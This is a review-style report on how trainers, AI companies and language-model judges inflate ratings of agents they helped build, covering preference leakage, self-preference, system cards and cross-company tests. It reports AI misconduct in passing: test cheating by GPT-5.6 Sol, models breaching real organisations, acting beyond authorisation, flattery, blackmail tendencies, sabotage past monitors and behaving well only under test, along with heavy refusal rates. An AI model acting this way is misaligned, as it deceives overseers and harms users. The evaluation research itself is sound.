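
Sometimes the trainer's higher score is correct because she knows more. Suppose the grieving owner told the agent a week earlier that his vet had already gone through the missed symptoms with him and that he could not bear to hear about them again. The trainer has read that conversation and gives the reply a 9. Independent participants who see only the last exchange rate it lower because they think the agent dodged the question. The difference in scores would then come from their missing context rather than from her bias.

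Like trainers, people who judge themselves have private information. Kenny describes a theory by Simine Vazire that people judge themselves more accurately than others do when a trait is hard to observe, and less accurately when the trait is highly evaluative, as intelligence is. Moral conduct is evaluative, and some of what matters about it is hard to see from a transcript, so the theory implies that the trainer has both an advantage and a handicap. Kenny also reports a 2010 review by Connelly and Ones in which personality ratings by another person predicted success at work and in education better than self-ratings did in nine of ten tests, so private information evidently does not guarantee better judgement.

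*The Illusion of Moral Superiority* offers a way to allow for such differences in knowledge. People know more about themselves than about the average person, so it can be reasonable for them to give others more moderate scores. The method separates the rational part of a person's self-enhancement from the irrational part by estimating how highly he could reasonably rate himself, given how he rates others and how similar people's self-ratings are to one another. A trainer who knows her agent well and barely knows the others could defend her ratings on the same grounds. That defence fails if everyone judges from the same record, which is a good reason to show the independent participants the earlier conversation. Someone other than the trainer should decide what else belongs in the record, because she might choose background that favours her agent.

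Outsiders can also be too harsh. If they are strict with every agent, the model counts that as low leniency and removes it, but it does not remove strictness that falls on some agents more than others. Suppose the outsiders dislike hearing a machine express sympathy, and only the trainer's agent does so. Their dislike will lower the model's estimate of that agent's merit, and the trainer will seem more biased for not sharing it. The same happens if researchers tell the outsiders that a company designed one agent's replies and say nothing about the others, since people judge a machine's decision more strictly when they know that engineers programmed it.

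### Why agreement among raters is not moral truth

In the model, an agent's "merit" means only how highly the people who happened to rate it scored it. Suppose some people think honesty requires mentioning the vet and give the trainer's agent a 3, while others think kindness forbids it and give a 9. The trainer also gives it a 9. If four-fifths of the raters agree with her, their average is 7.8 and she appears 1.2 points too generous. If only a fifth do, the average is 4.2 and she appears 4.8 points too generous. The difference comes entirely from who was recruited, because the agent's conduct and her judgement of it are the same in both cases.

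One response is to choose raters who represent the public. This prevents a company from picking a friendly panel, and it is the right choice if the question is what the public will accept. But the public can be wrong. A representative panel of free citizens in a slaveholding society might have agreed closely that an agent behaved well when it helped return a man who had escaped slavery. A trainer who rightly gave that agent a low score would have shown a large gap from the panel's ratings, in the unfavourable direction.

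Agreement among raters is stronger evidence when they reach the same verdict independently, from different moral starting points and with the relevant facts in front of them, because they are then less likely to have all made the same mistake. If a Kantian, a utilitarian and a nurse who has sat with many bereaved people all object that the agent falsely claimed to have consulted a vet, a trainer who still gives the agent a 9 needs a very good argument. If they disagree about whether the agent should have mentioned a vet at all, the difference between the trainer's rating and their average is weak evidence against her.

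A large own-agent gap is a reason to ask the trainer to explain her score, and the rest of the design indicates what kind of explanation to expect. If the gap disappears when the label changes, she has little justification for her score. If like-minded people agree with her after reading what the replies left out, the disagreement is moral, and more ratings will not resolve it.

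## Language models as judges of models they helped to train

Language models can be both trainers and raters, and researchers have run experiments with them that nobody seems to have run with people. A model can train another model by writing the examples it learns from, as the teacher model does in Maiya and colleagues' method for training character. It can also score answers during training or, as in constitutional AI, criticise and compare them using a list of rules that people wrote. Developers often ask a model to judge the finished agent as well, because it can read thousands of exchanges quickly and cheaply.

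Suppose a company has a large model write thousands of replies to grieving pet owners, trains a smaller model on them, and then asks the large model to rate the smaller one's conduct. If the large model's replies never mentioned the vet, the smaller model's probably won't either, and the large model may not mark it down for the omission.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this arrangement. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives a model an inflated score because the judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. They define three such relations:

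- The same model writes the data and judges the result.
- One model inherits from the other, because developers built it by fine-tuning the other or by training on its output.
- Both belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They chose versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid students that had already acquired another model's tendencies. The three teacher models then judged the students' answers in pairs on two sets of general questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

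To measure the bias, let WR(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge. The preference leakage score for a pair of teachers is:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

where AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

The formula measures the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers. If each judge picks its own student 60% of the time and the other 40%, both students average 50% and the score is 20%. A judge's general leniency has little effect, because the judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. But the score depends on how evenly matched the students are. If the first student wins 80% under its own teacher and 60% under the other, the judges still differ by 20 points, but the score rises to about 24%.

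| Teachers that also judged | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. Gemini's preferences may be unusual, or GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that neither favors its own student over the other's. Either way, having taught a student was not enough to produce a measurable bias. A score near zero also does not prove that the judges are fair, since two judges that miss the same faults would agree about both students.

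The researchers then varied the training method and how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. In these tests, they used only the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| What the judge had to do with the training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wrote the examples | 23.6% |
| Taught the model that wrote the examples (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| Taught the model that wrote the examples (different prompts) | 22.3% |
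| Belongs to the same series as the model that wrote them | 8.9% |
| Belongs to the same family but an older series | 2.8% |
| Chose the better of two answers during training | 5.2% |
| Supplied examples in the prompt, without any training | −2.7% |

The bias was almost as strong when one of the judge's students wrote the training data instead of the judge, so a company can't make a judge independent simply by doing this. It was much weaker when the judge chose between answers instead of writing them, though this may be partly because choosing changed the students less. It also grew with the proportion of the training data that the judge had written, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

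### Why the bias is hard to detect

The judges mostly could not tell which answers came from their own students. When shown single answers, they were right between 41% and 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to pick their student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time and Gemini 44%. Llama was right only 30% of the time, which is too far below chance to be guessing. It may have detected a difference between the answers but misidentified which one was its student's. A small text classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the teachers had left clear traces in their students' answers.

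Some of those traces were stylistic. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in a different style without changing their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The remaining score may come from format, from content, or from style that the rewriting missed.

The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on questions that allow several good answers, such as writing. It was also stronger when judges gave reasons about fairness than when they gave reasons about completeness. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but this seems to be a slip, because the data it describes and the paper's conclusion both indicate more bias on subjective questions. Inflated scores are also hardest to catch on subjective questions, because anyone can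 check a sum, but an essay or a condolence has no answer key. Most developers do not disclose what data they used, so outsiders often cannot tell when to suspect a judge.

### From general questions to moral conduct

Li and colleagues did not set out to study moral conduct, but their results suggest that model judges would be biased about it too, because judging whether the reply to the grieving owner was honest and kind is more like judging an essay than checking a sum. The finding about fairness also suggests this, though it depends on GPT-4o's sorting of the judges' stated reasons.

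The effect may be smaller or larger when a model judges the moral conduct of agents it helped to train. If half of a judge's bias comes from favoring its own style, the bias should be smaller when the judge reads a plain record of what an agent did, such as which files it deleted. The bias could be larger when a company uses the teacher to pass on values. The general prompts spread the teacher's moral habits only incidentally, whereas thousands of replies about dead pets would teach the smaller model one answer to one moral question.

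Evidence from customer service bears a little more directly on moral conduct. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how service agents handled complaints in multi-turn conversations. After adjusting for differences in how the judges used the scale, it found that each judge favoured agents from its own model family most. The effect was strong for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. But handling a complaint well takes competence as well as decency, and belonging to the same model family is a weaker connection than having trained the agent.

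DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, found no such bias in a small study. They trained two models to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of their five judges met the criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. One check was whether the gap between judges from different families changed as the models learned from more examples. Every model had learned from at least 1,000, so this check could have missed a bias that had already reached full strength by then. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers.

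Model judges may also share a bias towards a model's own account of its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to match its self-reports, while human ratings of the same behaviour do not. Length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the match. Several model judges could therefore agree that an agent follows the principles it states when people who read the same exchanges would disagree.

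### Self-preference and self-recognition

A simpler bias appears when a model judges text it wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They use "favour" and "recognise" only to describe how a model scores and sorts text, and don't assume that it has any notion of itself.

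"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship.

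Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with their authors' names and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2. A model might also favour familiar text without identifying its author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

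Familiarity would explain preference leakage better than recognition does, since Li and colleagues' judges favoured students whose work they could not identify.

### How much of the preference is earned

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely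 to prefer their own answer.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) questioned whether these wrong votes have anything to do with authorship. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. So they took questions that a judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how much less likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance of winning, only 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 was about 18 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

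Across 37,448 comparisons, this correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. It removed about 99% on one set of mathematics problems but less on some open-ended tasks, with 79% removed on following general instructions and 68% on truthfulness. For those last two, however, other models had decided which answers were better, and those models may also be biased.

The other 90% still matters for whether a trainer's score is too high. Those votes went to wrong answers, and a judge that makes such errors may also have written them into the training data. If the large model cannot tell a tactful omission from an evasive one, it will approve evasive replies from any agent, and Roytburg and colleagues' method would correctly find no self-favouring. But the model will also have taught its student to be evasive. The correction isolates something close to favouritism and leaves out the judge's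 other errors, from which selected error arises.

Other studies control for quality differently. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) groups answers that score about equally on a benchmark and compares each judge's choices with a baseline that excludes that judge's answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other models give the same answer. This removes differences in quality, much as a cross-rating design removes differences in agent merit. Using ranks also removes most differences in leniency between judges.

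### Twelve models rate one another

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rate one another's answers and their own. Each model wrote 35 questions, and all 12 answered all 420 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 10. In the main condition, the models saw the answers in random order and without names. A model's peer score is the average of the scores the other 11 gave it.

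Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, although several showed no bias or scored themselves lower. Subtracting peer scores from self-scores mixes self-bias with leniency, as Margalit and colleagues acknowledge. Their data suggest that this is a serious problem, because models with better answers tended to give others lower scores (the correlation between a model's leniency as a judge and its own peer score was −0.685). The subtraction therefore probably understates the self-bias of the best models, since they are strict with everyone, and overstates that of the weakest.

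The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 12 models, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Part of it is also an arithmetic artifact, because the best model judges only its rivals' weaker answers and so looks strict even if it is not. If leniency and merit varied equally and were unrelated, this effect alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18 in a group of 12.

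Peer scores tracked accuracy better than self-scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.904, compared with 0.538 for self-scores. One of the researchers also rated 540 answers to the models' own questions, many of which were open-ended, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.520 with the peer scores. None of the models had trained another, so the experiment measures self-preference rather than a trainer's bias. The same design would work for trainers if each model first taught a student and then rated all the students.

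### Changing the judge from inside

Researchers can also intervene in a model judge in ways they cannot with a person. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to reduce self-preference by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B when it chose fairly between its own news summary and one by GPT-3.5, and when it wrongly chose its own. They used the average difference between the two as a "steering vector", which they added to the activations during later judgements. They also tried finding a vector by optimisation, and retraining the judge with direct preference optimisation. A panel of three other models decided which summary was really better.

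| Method | Unearned votes for itself that changed | Earned votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for the other model that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Retraining | 49% | 11% | 8% |

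An ideal method would change every vote in the first column and none in the other two. The averaged vector corrected nearly all the unearned votes but also overturned nearly all the earned ones, so it did about as well as a judge that always voted against itself. Retraining corrected only half the unearned votes, but it changed far fewer of the votes that should have stayed the same. The experiment tested one small judge on one task, so other judges might respond differently.

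Reminding the judge about self-preference corrected none of Llama's unearned votes. Li and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4 judged models trained on its output. Using human verdicts as the standard, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred those models than wrongly preferred their rivals. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias left the difference at about 18 points, while adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

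### Which causes apply to a model

Favouritism can affect a model judge, but it usually needs a cue. Unlike a human trainer, who remembers working on her agent, a model normally begins each judgement with no record of having written the training data. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge whether it or another model had written a text shifted its scores. Depending on the judge, the labels raised scores for its "own" work, lowered scores for others' work, did both, or lowered all scores. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it. Both studies concern a model's own work, so it remains uncertain how a judge would respond to being told that it had trained the agent.

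Selected error applies to models at least as strongly as to people. If the large model overlooks evasive replies, it is likely to do so both when it writes the examples and when it scores the student. Ten human trainers would have different blind spots, but every copy of the model will have the same ones, so asking it to score the agent ten times would not remove the error.

Value agreement can also occur, whether or not models hold moral views, when a model consistently scores one kind of conduct above another and has taught its student to behave that way. If a company gives the large model principles that put gentleness before completeness, the model may write gentle replies, train an agent to give them, and then rate that agent highly. Strangers who think the owner should hear about the vet would disagree with the company's principles as well as with the judge. A preference for the student's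 sentence rhythm or bullet points is different, because nobody would defend it as a moral reason for a high score.

Researchers could separate these causes more easily in models than in people. They could give several models different moral principles, have each train a student, and ask all of them to rate every student with true labels, false labels and no labels. They could then repeat the ratings with a list of what each reply left out, using a fresh copy of each judge without access to the first score. None of these studies did this for moral conduct.

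## AI companies rating the conduct of their own models

A company that rates the conduct of a model it trained can make all the mistakes a single trainer can. Its staff may be proud of the model, miss the same faults they missed in training, and judge it by principles they wrote. The company also sells the model, so a good rating helps it release the model on time and win customers. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because staff decide which tests to run, which odd results to investigate and how to word the conclusion. Each time, they can make a defensible choice that also suits the release schedule.

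Commercial interest can also make a company stricter. A company will lose business if its model deletes a customer's files or breaks into a stranger's computers, so it has good reason to catch such behaviour early. It has less reason to look for faults that customers like. For example, it gains little from discovering that its model comforts grieving pet owners too readily. Similarly, trial users had seemed to like OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users.

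### What Anthropic and METR tested in Claude Opus 5.5

Companies usually publish their ratings in a system card, a document that describes a new model and the tests they ran on it before release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model did better than any Anthropic had tested before on its "automated behavioral audit", which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic calls the audit its most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning how well a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

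*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the audit. Anthropic's researchers started with 250 short instructions, each outlining a situation to test. A version of Claude Opus 4 with reduced safety training turned these into full scenarios and played the user, usually for 16 turns on each side. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, and the researchers reviewed some of the material. Anthropic has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. If Claude models still write and score most of the audit, Anthropic's principles have shaped the test situations and the judge as well as the agent being tested.

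Anthropic has tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, according to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The small model Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that the label hardly affects the newer judges' scores, but the test does not cover evasions that the judge and the agent both miss.

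Anthropic names two outside testers of Opus 5.5, Frontier Design and the research organisation METR. METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and gave it five tasks. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR states that its summary does not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic writes in the system card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. That agreement therefore concerns what the model can do, not how it behaves. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions the external evaluators in the sentence just before the audit result, so a hurried reader could easily think that they had confirmed that result.

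Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 did best on the audit thus rests on the company's own test of its own model. The claim may well be true, but if Anthropic also used the audit to choose between versions during development, some of the model's top score is probably luck.

The system card also includes unfavourable results. In tests of agents without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations but better on biological weapons. A developer can count such faults once it has decided which requests a model should refuse, but Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is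 "low" requires much more judgement.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed the alignment risk of another model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low", and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Two months later, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a less favourable rating, which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency had reported at the end of July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

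Anthropic lowered its own rating, which simple favouritism would not predict. The timing is less reassuring, because some of the conduct had already happened when the company published the July rating, and it attributes the change to the disclosures rather than to a worse score on its usual tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the full argument for the new rating. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. A blind spot shared by its staff and tools could affect all four. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is hardly an independent reviewer.

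The report lists several limitations, including that models may notice they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could mislead independent raters as badly as it misleads its developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined this possibility in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. It looked for sabotage of safety research and studied whether the models could tell a test from real use. The study shows that outsiders can test models' conduct as well as their ability, though it covers only a narrow part of conduct.

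### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month as Opus 5.5. In its safety overview, OpenAI writes that it now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

Some of the published figures come from tests that OpenAI built. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI had used new training techniques to make Astra more robust. If the attacks used in training resembled those in the test, the figure overstates how well Astra would resist new attacks. OpenAI also has outsiders attack the model, which is a partial safeguard.

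OpenAI kept changing its assessment of Astra after the release. According to a log in the system card, on 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a health test that it had misconfigured. The same day it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Publishing the changes is good practice, and old tests often need repair. Still, a company that can revise a test and rescore its own model has a freedom that independent raters lack. Results on the new versions also come too late to affect the decision to release.

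Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare each new model with their own earlier ones. These comparisons help track progress, but they can't show whether Anthropic rates Claude more generously than OpenAI rates GPT.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both also reported results for their own models. This is the closest AI companies have publicly come to cross-rating.

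Anthropic examined how readily the models helped simulated users do harm, flattered them, reported wrongdoing to outsiders or resisted being shut down. It also tested whether they could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse, including requests for drug recipes and for advice on planning attacks. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree. In some long conversations, models came to encourage users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this especially often.

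Bowman and colleagues judged o3, a competitor's model, to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. This verdict deserves more trust than the opposite verdict would, because it ran against the company's interest. They are less consistent about o4-mini, which they group with o3 in their summary but later describe as worse than Claude on many measures.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed. Claude did very well on conflicting instructions but less well than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. In the tests for invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in the tests for scheming.

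Whether Claude's refusals were good conduct depends partly on the rater's values. OpenAI credited Claude with recognising its own uncertainty but thought so many refusals made it less useful. A rater who cares most about not being misled might think the refusals were worth the loss of usefulness. Companies often differ in this way. In later research with outside partners, Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which principles conflict, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. A company that scores a rival's model by its own principles may mark the model down for following different ones.

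The tests were not neutral in other ways either, though the distortions did not all favour the company that ran them:

| Feature of the 2025 tests | Models it probably helped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's format for using tools, which it had optimised for Claude | Claude |
| Anthropic's scenarios about blackmail and leaks, which it had designed around Claude's known faults | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's conversations with conflicting instructions, which testers had found by attacking particular models | Claude |
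| Errors by OpenAI's automatic grader in one jailbreak test | OpenAI's |

GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tool format in about 6% of all conversations, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then not doing so. The second and third rows show the opposite effect. Developers build tests around the faults they have already found in their own models, so another company's model can score well simply because it has different faults. Similarly, a trainer who tests every agent for the lies she has corrected in her own would make other trainers' agents look more honest than they are.

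### Why two companies are too few

The exchange falls well short of full cross-rating. The companies used different tests and scales, so their scores are not directly comparable. Both said they were not aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better. No independent raters scored the same conversations. In Anthropic's audit, a Claude model did the scoring, though it usually could not see which model it was judging.

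Even if the two companies had used identical tests, their scores could not have shown how much each overrated its own models. Suppose company A scores its own models 8 and company B's models 6, while B scores its own models 8 and A's models 6. On average, the companies overrate their own models by 2 points. Each could be overrating its models by 2, but the scores would be the same if A overrated its models by 4 and B not at all, provided A was a stricter rater than B and had worse models. The round-robin formula for rater leniency fails here for the same reason, since it divides by n − 2, where n is the number of raters, and this is zero when there are two. Telling the two cases apart would require a third company or a panel of independent raters.

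The companies also had reasons to be polite. They showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each may have hoped for fair treatment in return. Rivalry could instead have made them harsher.

### What outsiders found and what developers admitted

METR (2026) set out to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that its prompts can influence how often models cheat.

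OpenAI may have seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it had not necessarily missed the problem. The same doubt applies to the 2025 exchange. OpenAI responded that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic went slightly further and acknowledged that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models, but this doesn't show how far Anthropic had overrated Claude.

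Developers also publish damaging findings about their own models. Before the exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic had reported Claude's tendencies to blackmail people and to contact outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Withholding a flagship product is costly, and the decision shows that a company can sometimes act on its own rating against its commercial interest.

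But developers can recognise the kind of fault found in GPT-6.1 Astra without much moral argument, since an agent either had permission to do something or did not. The decision also came when publicised incidents had made such faults dangerous to ignore. It is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would judge a tactful evasion that its staff like. No collection of cases can show how often developers overrate their models, because bad results that companies keep private are not counted.

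### Who chooses, pays and gives access

An outside evaluator may still depend on the model's developer. The published arrangements differ in what the developer provided and how much control it had over the text:

| Evaluation | Access | Developer's control over publication | Was conduct tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary | No |
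| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a "railfree" version and its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to review and approve the post | Mainly as cheating on tasks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other | Public models, with some safety filters relaxed | Each saw the other's results before publication | Yes |

METR was not paid for its work on Opus 5.5, so it had no fee to lose. But it needed Anthropic's permission to test the model before release, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company if it wants to test the next one. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic reviewed it. For Sol, METR agreed to let OpenAI approve the whole post because the company had shared sensitive information. The post still included the cheating result, so the approval requirement did not prevent criticism, though readers cannot know whether it softened any.

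Evaluators can avoid much of this by waiting until a model is public. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents tests of public models. These tests also concern capabilities, not conduct. Testing after release gives the evaluator more freedom but comes too late to stop the release, and it usually reveals less about how the company trained the model.

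Embedded evaluators would address that weakness. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working inside a company could in principle see the versions it rejected, the tests it dropped and the arguments before a release. They could also grow close to the staff and begin to favour what the staff favour, just as employees in Angelovski and colleagues' hiring experiment came to favour their manager's choice. Much would depend on whether the company can choose its evaluators, end their contracts or delay their reports.

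At the White House on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for an external auditor alongside internal controls. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to "self-police", and breaking it carries no legal penalty. A company that can withdraw from an audit has considerable influence over the auditor, even if it never interferes with the findings.

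Legislation can make audits mandatory, and Illinois' SB 315 provides for them from 2028. But an auditor whom the developer selects and pays still has a reason to please the developer. A public body could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditor and paying from a common fund. It would also need to specify what the auditor examines, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety procedures could approve a system card without rating any conversations.

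## Methods that reduce the bias

Even without a public auditor, a trainer can make her agent's rating more trustworthy by changing who scores the agent, what the raters know and how they score. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on people who rate the moral conduct of agents they trained. The best evidence comes from medicine, with a little from firms and software testing. Support for several of the methods comes mostly from reasoning.

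### Hiding whose agent it is

Blinding reduces favouritism by hiding which replies came from the trainer's own agent. Someone else removes the names from her agent's replies, mixes them with other agents' replies to the same situations, and gives her the whole set in random order.

Some clinical trials test the effect of blinding. Two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The assessors gave yes-or-no verdicts, most of which called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

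Each trial produced two odds ratios, one from blinded assessors and one from unblinded assessors. The odds ratio is the odds that the new treatment fails divided by the odds that the comparison treatment fails, so a lower figure makes the new treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors'. At that average, a blinded odds ratio of 0.80 would correspond to an unblinded one of about 0.51. The researchers call this an exaggeration of 36%, though the true figure could plausibly lie between 4% and 57%.

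Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, 18% fewer among patients on the comparison treatment and 35% fewer among those on the new one. Similarly, the managers in the hiring experiment overrated all three employees, but overrated their own choice most.

Misjudging a few patients was enough to produce this bias. In the median trial, the two kinds of assessor agreed about 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on 3% would have removed the difference between their results. Similarly, a trainer could agree with a blinded rater about most of a hundred exchanges but excuse the three worst.

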